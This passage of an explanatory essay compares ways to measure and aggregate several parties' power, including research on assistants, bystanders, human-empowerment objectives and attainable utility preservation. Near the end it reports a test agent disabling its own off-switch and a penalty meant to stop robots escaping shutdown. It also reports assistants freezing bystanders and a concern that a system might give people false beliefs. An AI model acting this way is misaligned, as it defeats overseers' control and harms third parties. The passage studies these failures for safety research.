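If members take turns, with member i controlling the coalition for a fraction tᵢ of the time and getting nothing otherwise, that member's average utility is tᵢVᵢ, which rises exactly when Vᵢ does. Two members who always alternate would average 4 each from (8, 0) and (0, 8), and 5 each from (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the second pair is better for them. They would have done better still by taking (6, 6) every time.

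Taking turns also requires that no turn spoils the next. If the grower uses the first year to drain the marsh, the bird member's turn is worth 2 instead of 10. And the coalition has to remember whose turn it is. Hayes and colleagues note that with several objectives, it can help to let a plan depend on more than the current state, for example on the rewards received so far. When there is only one objective and the problem is fully observable, the current state is enough.

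Separate entries are also right when one goal is selected before the plan is chosen and only that goal counts. Kamala learns her mood before she picks a film, so she never needs one film to suit both moods. Hayes and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which the planner prepares a coverage set and picks from it once the user's utility function is known.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure one person's power by asking how likely the person would be to reach each goal they might have if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. They then combine the answers into one number. A person who is certain to reach whichever of eight goals they pursue scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits, even if reaching one would rule out the others. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic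 Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that each term assumes a different hypothetical goal and a different policy for the person, while the AI system's policy stays the same. This is reasonable for one person, who will pursue only the goal they actually have.

Drawing lots for who decides is slightly different for separate people, because the loser has to live with the winner's choice. If Ann and Ben draw lots, Ben's expected utility is his chance of winning times his entry in the vector, plus Ann's chance of winning times the utility her favourite plan gives him. The vector leaves out the second term. That term is zero when the options are (10, 0) and (0, 10), but on the farm the pasture plan gives the bird member 3.

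The vector also ranks acquisitions correctly when the members can divide the whole gain. If they can transfer utility one for one, and the list of plans includes these transfers, the best plan for the first member is to produce the largest total and give it all to that member.

| Options before transfers | Largest total | Vector with transfers | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6), (8, 0), (0, 8) | 12 | (12, 12) | 6 |
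| (10, 0), (0, 10) | 10 | (10, 10) | 5 |
| (7, 7) | 14 | (14, 14) | 7 |

The vector still assigns everything to each member, as with the cake. But each entry is now always twice the equal share, so it rises and falls with what the members can have together. This is the case in which the classical theory could describe a coalition by one number. The farm's members could use the vector this way for money, but not for nesting sites that only one of them wants.

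### POWER when other people are acting too

In a project that Turner mentored, Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER from a single planner to games. He begins with a team working on a shared project. How well one member can do depends on whether the others carry out that member's wishes, sabotage them, or pursue their own aims. Each entry in the attainable-utility vector is the utility one member could attain if the others carried out that member's wishes.

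Stavrianos's definition uses a *Bayesian game*, in which each player first receives a randomly drawn type that determines what they want, and all the players then choose actions without seeing one another's choices. A strategy says what a player does for each type. Fix a strategy for everyone, and write σ for the whole collection and σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i. Then

POWER(i, σ) = E[max over actions aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)],

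where fᵢ is the reward that player i expects from action aᵢ when their type is tᵢ, and the outer average is over types. In words, it is how well player i could do on average by choosing the best action for each goal while everybody else carried on as before.

His main result concerns *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. The players' POWER then adds up to at least c, because each player's best response gives at least as much as their current strategy, and the rewards from the current strategies add up to c. The total is exactly c only in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

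For example, suppose the farm hides a load of hay worth 10 in one of two barns, and a neighbour may search one barn and keep whatever is there. If the farm always uses the north barn and the neighbour always searches the south one, the farm's POWER is 10. The neighbour's is also 10, because switching to the north barn would win the hay. Their POWER adds up to 20, although the hay is worth only 10. If both choose a barn at random, neither can do better than an expected 5, so the total is 10.

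The total therefore falls as people play better, which Stavrianos admits seems unintuitive at first. A missed opportunity counts twice, once for the player who missed it and once for the player who benefits. When nobody misses any, POWER is scarce, so one player can gain it only if another loses it. For example, if the farm builds a third barn and both sides adapt, the farm's POWER rises from 5 to 6.67 and the neighbour's falls from 5 to 3.33. Stavrianos suggests that gaining POWER tends to come at another player's expense in other games too, but he proves this only for constant-sum games. The theorem doesn't apply to a purchase that makes both the farm and its neighbour richer.

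If a coalition's members act separately, they can be outsiders to one another too. Heitzig and Potham allow for this by averaging other people's behaviour over all the goals they might have. Suppose Ann and Ben each seem equally likely to want the last cake or not, and they toss a coin if both want it. Ignoring delay, Ann's chance of getting the cake if she wants it is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and so is Ben's. This is more realistic than treating each as certain to get the cake, but the two chances still add up to 3/2 when there is only one cake. If both want it, each has only a 1/2 chance.

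### When outsiders react

Holding the outsiders' behaviour fixed can also mislead, because an acquisition may change how they behave. Suppose the farm can buy a powerful pump, and a neighbour upstream decides whether to dam the stream they share after seeing whether the farm has bought the pump. The figures for the three members are the best the farm could then do for each separately.

| Farm | Neighbour | Grain | Cattle | Birds | Neighbour's utility |
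|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the pump | Leaves the stream alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Declines the pump | Builds the dam | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Buys the pump | Leaves the stream alone | 14 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Buys the pump | Builds the dam | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The pump raises every entry if the neighbour's choice doesn't depend on it, whether that choice is to leave the stream alone or build the dam. But the neighbour prefers to leave the stream alone when there is no pump, by 8 to 6, and to build the dam when there is one, by 5 to 3. Buying the pump therefore makes every member worse off, taking the farm from (10, 10, 10) to (9, 8, 6).

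Comparing only what the members could guarantee would not have helped. If the neighbour does the worst it can, the pump raises the vector from (7, 7, 5) to (9, 8, 6). That comparison is misleading because it assumes the neighbour builds a dam even if the farm doesn't buy the pump, when it would have no reason to. The cooperative needs to know what the neighbour wants, so that it can compare buying the pump with refusing it, given how the neighbour would respond to each. Stavrianos's definition allows this comparison only if the neighbour's fixed strategy is a rule such as "build the dam if the farm buys a pump". He planned to extend the measure to decisions made in sequence, where such rules matter.

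The neighbour's reply may also depend on how the neighbour expects the farm to use the pump. A farm run only for birds might take so little water that a dam would not be worth building, which would make the bird member's entry 11. But the neighbour will respond to the plan the members are likely to agree on, and if that plan includes a lot of irrigated wheat, the neighbour will build the dam. The farm could then attain at most 6 for the birds, even if the members later ran it entirely for the birds.

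## What happens when a system is built to protect or add up several parties' power?

The farm's members choose for themselves, but an outsider's choices can also determine what several people are able to do. AI researchers have studied this with assistants that act for one person, several people, or a list of possible goals. Their work is the closest there is to experimental evidence on whether adding up entries protects each of them, although the entries differ from a coalition's. In most of this work, an entry measures one person's ability to reach many possible goals, so it can rise while the one thing that person wants becomes unattainable. In the oldest experiments, each entry is an extra goal that the designers gave to a single agent and that nobody holds.

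### An assistant, a user and a bystander

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how an assistant that serves one person affects someone else nearby. Each simulated world is a five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square and earn one point on arrival, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant can clear their way or block it.

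For each person, they measured *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the person's actions over the next few steps (three in the experiments) and the resulting state. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If four equally likely moves lead to four different squares, a person's empowerment is 2 bits. If the boxes keep the person on the same square whichever move they make, it is 0.

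Empowerment differs from attainable utility. A person who is always carried by others to their favourite square, whatever they do, has the highest attainable utility but no empowerment. Empowerment can also be high when attainable utility is low, as when a person can reach many squares but wants none of them.

The assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting for less, is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and trained assistants with two objectives. The figures are the shares of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

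| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows. The ability to freeze the bystander made little difference when the assistant's objective was to empower the user, but an assistant that pursued the user's inferred goal used it in ways that harmed the bystander almost everywhere. Yang and colleagues suggest that this second assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The first assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

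They also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose overall. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. If the assistant chooses trade-offs more often than the random assistant does, by a total of η over the discounted episode, the bystander loses at least ηδ from them. The assistant therefore disempowers the bystander if ηδ is more than the bystander's gains from everything else. The proof does little more than add up gains and losses, but it explains why the same layouts can produce such different results. The outcome depends on how often the assistant chooses trade-offs, as well as on whether they are available.

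Some of the losses depend on the choice of baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learns to leave the box there because moving it never helps the user. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident, so against that baseline the trained assistant counts as disempowering the bystander, even though it only left them alone. If the baseline were an assistant that does nothing, the bystander would show no loss.

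### Adding up both people's empowerment

In a separate, preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which each person had to pick up a key before entering a goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts.

In those 106 layouts, maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. Compared with the assistant that served only the user, it also raised the bystander's reward across the 106 layouts and lowered the user's. The sum gave the user and the bystander equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to decide whom to put first. The assistant would need to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

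These results are encouraging for the bystander, but simple arithmetic predicts their direction. Suppose the assistant that serves only the user gives the two people empowerments of U₀ and B₀, and the assistant that maximises the sum gives them U₁ and B₁. If both maximise perfectly, U₁ can't exceed U₀, and U₁ + B₁ can't be less than U₀ + B₀. It follows that

B₁ ≥ B₀ + (U₀ − U₁) ≥ B₀.

So whatever the layout, maximizing the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment, instead of the user's alone, can't lower the bystander's empowerment or raise the user's. In the experiment, learned assistants, which only approximate the maximum, mostly fit this inequality, and the user lost reward as well as empowerment.

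The inequality gives no such protection against a loss relative to the random assistant. Suppose only the following results are possible, in bits.

| Assistant | User | Bystander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Serves only the user | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Maximises the sum | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Maximising the sum restores most of what the bystander had lost, but still leaves the bystander below 2. A sum protects an entry only when lowering it would lose more than the other entries would gain in total. This protects the entry more than leaving it out of the sum would, but less than a rule that it must not fall.

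### From reachable goals to one person's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that counts everyone's power but gives more weight to people who have little. Their 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective*, refines this objective and is the source of the measure of one person's power mentioned earlier. An AI system with this objective would try to keep people able to get whatever they might want, without trying to learn what that is.

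The calculation starts with one person and one possible goal, which is a set of states the person might like the world to be in. The person's capability C for that goal is their discounted chance of reaching it. C is 1 if the world is already in one of those states. Otherwise, it is the expected capability at the next step multiplied by a discount factor. C depends on how the person would actually behave if they had that goal, including any mistakes they would make.

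The second step combines the capabilities for all of a person's possible goals into individual power:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …), where ζ is greater than 1.

The 2026 paper derives this formula from a list of requirements. Labels on goals must not matter, and comparisons must not depend on goals that are equally attainable in both situations. Reducing every capability by the same factor must leave the ranking unchanged, which leads to raising C to an exponent. Another requirement, *reliability preference*, makes the exponent greater than 1. The logarithm follows from requiring that a person's power in two independent situations equal the sum of their power in each.

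With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

Under reliability preference, moving capability from a person's less attainable goal to their more attainable one increases their power. If a person can reach each of two goals with probability 0.8, their power is log₂ 1.28, or 0.36 bits. If the probabilities become 1 and 0.6, it rises to 0.44 bits. An assistant could thus raise someone's measured power while making the goal they actually have less likely to be achieved. This trade is sensible for a system that doesn't know which goal a person has, but a coalition that knows its members' goals would have no reason to make it.

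The formula assumes realistic behaviour, so extra options can also make a person less powerful. Heitzig and Potham analyse someone who picks the option they intended with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of options and β measures how careful the person is. The person's power is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, which give the person the equivalent of 5.3 certain choices, whereas 100 options give only 2.8. The earlier result that adding plans while keeping the old ones can't lower an entry assumed that the coalition would find the best plan on the longer list.

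### From individual power to an aggregate

The third step combines people:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …), where ξ is greater than 0.

If a person can reach N goals for certain, 2^I is N. With ξ = 1, the aggregate is therefore −log₂(1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + …), which rises when the sum of the reciprocals falls. This is the same as the earlier ranking by the sum of 1/uᵢ, with each person's utility replaced by the number of goals they can reach.

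The requirements again determine how the function of each person's power can curve. As before, reducing all capabilities by the same factor must not change any ranking. When power is measured in bits, this reduction subtracts the same amount from everyone, and only three kinds of function keep the rankings unchanged: one that rises ever faster with a person's power, a straight line, and one that levels off. The straight line would give the sum of everyone's bits.

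Heitzig and Potham give two further requirements, either of which rules out the first two functions and leaves only the one that levels off. One is that the aggregate must rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order. The other is that no gain for one person, however large, can make up for certain losses to another who started with equal power.

The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. Suppose Ann and Ben can each reach two goals for certain, so the reciprocals add up to 1. If Ann is left with one goal, her reciprocal alone is 1, and the sum stays above 1 however many goals Ben gains.

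But several people's gains can outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. Suppose three people have two goals each, so the reciprocals of their goal counts add up to 1.5. If one is left with a single goal and the others get five each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5, or 1.4, which raises the aggregate. Heitzig and Potham show that gains to k others, who each start with 1 bit, can't outweigh such a loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. In a coalition of 101, ξ would have to be at least about 6.7. The compensation rule for the geometric average also weakened as a coalition grew.

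The protection is weaker when a person has more than one option left. If two people have the same large number of options, taking one from the first is worthwhile if the second gains at least two. If the second already has twice as many options as the first, the second must gain at least five.

The last step combines the aggregates for all future times into one long-term score, in which later times count for less. The curvature here also discourages sacrificing power at one time for power at another, and it can even favour taking turns. Suppose Ann has 1 bit of power this year and 2 next year, and Ben can have either the same pattern or the opposite one. If the discount is negligible, the objective favours the opposite pattern, because the aggregate is the same in both years instead of low in one and high in the other.

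### A transfer between two people

Suppose Ann can reach 16 goals for certain and Ben can reach 2. An AI system could change this so that each could reach 4. With ξ = 1, the results are as follows.

| | Ann's power | Ben's power | Plain sum | Heitzig and Potham's aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 4 bits | 1 bit | 5 bits | 0.83 bits |
| After the transfer | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |

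The transfer lowers the plain sum, because Ann loses 2 bits and Ben gains only 1, but it raises Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, because the sum of the reciprocals falls from 0.5625 to 0.5. A system that maximised the plain sum would refuse the transfer and, given the chance, make the opposite one, halving Ben's goals to quadruple Ann's. A system that maximised the aggregate would take 12 of Ann's 16 goals so that Ben could have two more.

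Both systems can lower somebody's entry, but they differ in whose entry they lower. When entries are measured in bits, their plain sum ranks situations in the same order as a geometric average of the numbers of goals, so the aggregate favours the weaker person more strongly than the geometric average does.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this in both papers, listing redistribution of power between people, or between different times, among the behaviours that may be less desirable. They say it isn't clear whether redistribution should count as undesirable, since it happens only when it increases aggregate power. In the 2025 paper, they also predict that the system would "not disempower humans (by definition)". That is true of people in the aggregate but not of Ann, and the corresponding list in the 2026 paper omits the prediction.

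They also mention using the measure as a constraint on a system with some other objective. The system might have to keep long-term aggregate power from falling, though they warn that this could be impossible. Even if it were possible, the constraint wouldn't protect Ann, since the transfer raises aggregate power at the time it happens. To protect her, the constraint would have to apply to each person separately, as non-obstruction applies to each goal.

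The evidence for the objective is still thin. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested it in a small grid world with one robot and one person, who was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that a robot can learn to help from a measure of power alone. With only one person, though, the experiment couldn't test how the objective trades off one person's power against another's. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

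Heitzig and Potham's analysis of simple cases raises the worry, relevant to any group, that the system might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if accurate beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly and reach fewer of their goals. In a footnote, they also say that one could measure every group's power to reach collective goals and build the aggregate from that. This would be closer to measuring what a coalition can attain together, but they don't develop the idea.

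### Penalising change in either direction

Attainable utility preservation, the penalty method from the 2019 robot experiments, avoids trade-offs between entries by a different route, although its designers didn't intend it as a way to share power. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, subtract from the robot's reward a multiple λ of the following penalty, after scaling:

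penalty = |Q₁(act) − Q₁(do nothing)| + |Q₂(act) − Q₂(do nothing)| + …

Each Q is what the robot could attain for one auxiliary goal after acting or after doing nothing. The penalty uses absolute values, so it counts gains as well as losses, and a gain for one goal can't cancel a loss for another. In the farm example, using the members' goals as the auxiliary goals would give these unscaled figures:

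| Choice | Changes in grain, cattle, birds | Net change | Losses only | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a truck | +2, +1, 0 | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Drain part of the marsh | +9, +6, −6 | +9 | 6 | 21 |
| Drain all of the marsh | +10, +8, −8 | +10 | 8 | 26 |

Full drainage has the largest net gain and the largest penalty. The truck incurs a penalty even though it makes nobody worse off. An acquisition that raised all three entries by 8 would incur a penalty of 24, almost as much as full drainage.

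Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses to discourage the robot from escaping shutdown. Suppose the robot predicts that its designers will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it can attain nothing for any auxiliary goal, so escaping shutdown counts as a gain for all of them. A penalty on losses alone, like the one in an earlier method called relative reachability, would not penalise the escape. A coalition that wants more for its members has no such reason to discourage gains.

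The penalty also doesn't guarantee protection for any single entry. A large enough reward for the main task can outweigh the penalty, and when there are many auxiliary goals, a severe loss to one of them barely changes the scaled total.

The first tests used five small grid worlds, where a robot could, for example, push a crate into a corner and make it impossible to retrieve. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to discourage side effects. A version that learned without a model of its surroundings failed the test in which it could disable its own off-switch. Disabling the switch kept the robot running indefinitely, but so did waiting one step and disabling it then. For an auxiliary goal that rewards staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch was only 1, because the act was compared with a single step of inaction. The penalty would have been 250 if the act had been compared with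 shutdown.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved their experiments to SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns and can wreck others that earn it nothing. They used one auxiliary goal, generated from images the agent saw while exploring at random, and compared the results with those of the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

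| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, with more to damage | 63% | lower |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | similar |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

The agents were trained and tested in the same environments. Increasing the penalty made them more cautious, and a strong enough penalty stopped them from moving at all, as one would expect from a rule that penalizes every change.

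A single goal can stand in for many others. Turner and colleagues suggest this is because what an agent can attain for different goals tends to rise and fall together, so destroying a pattern is bad for most goals. Where that holds, protecting one entry also protects the others with little sacrifice. A coalition needs a careful measure when it doesn't hold, as with the marsh. The SafeLife results therefore provide little evidence about how the method would treat members whose goals conflict.

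In his 2022 dissertation, Turner presents the method as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says that he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. He also recasts the side-effect problem as a game in which a person tells the AI system its objective only after some delay. To do well, the system maximises its expected performance over the objectives it might receive, which is again an average over goals and allows the same trade-offs. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extended the penalty from attainable utilities to other kinds of score and adjusted its strength during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.
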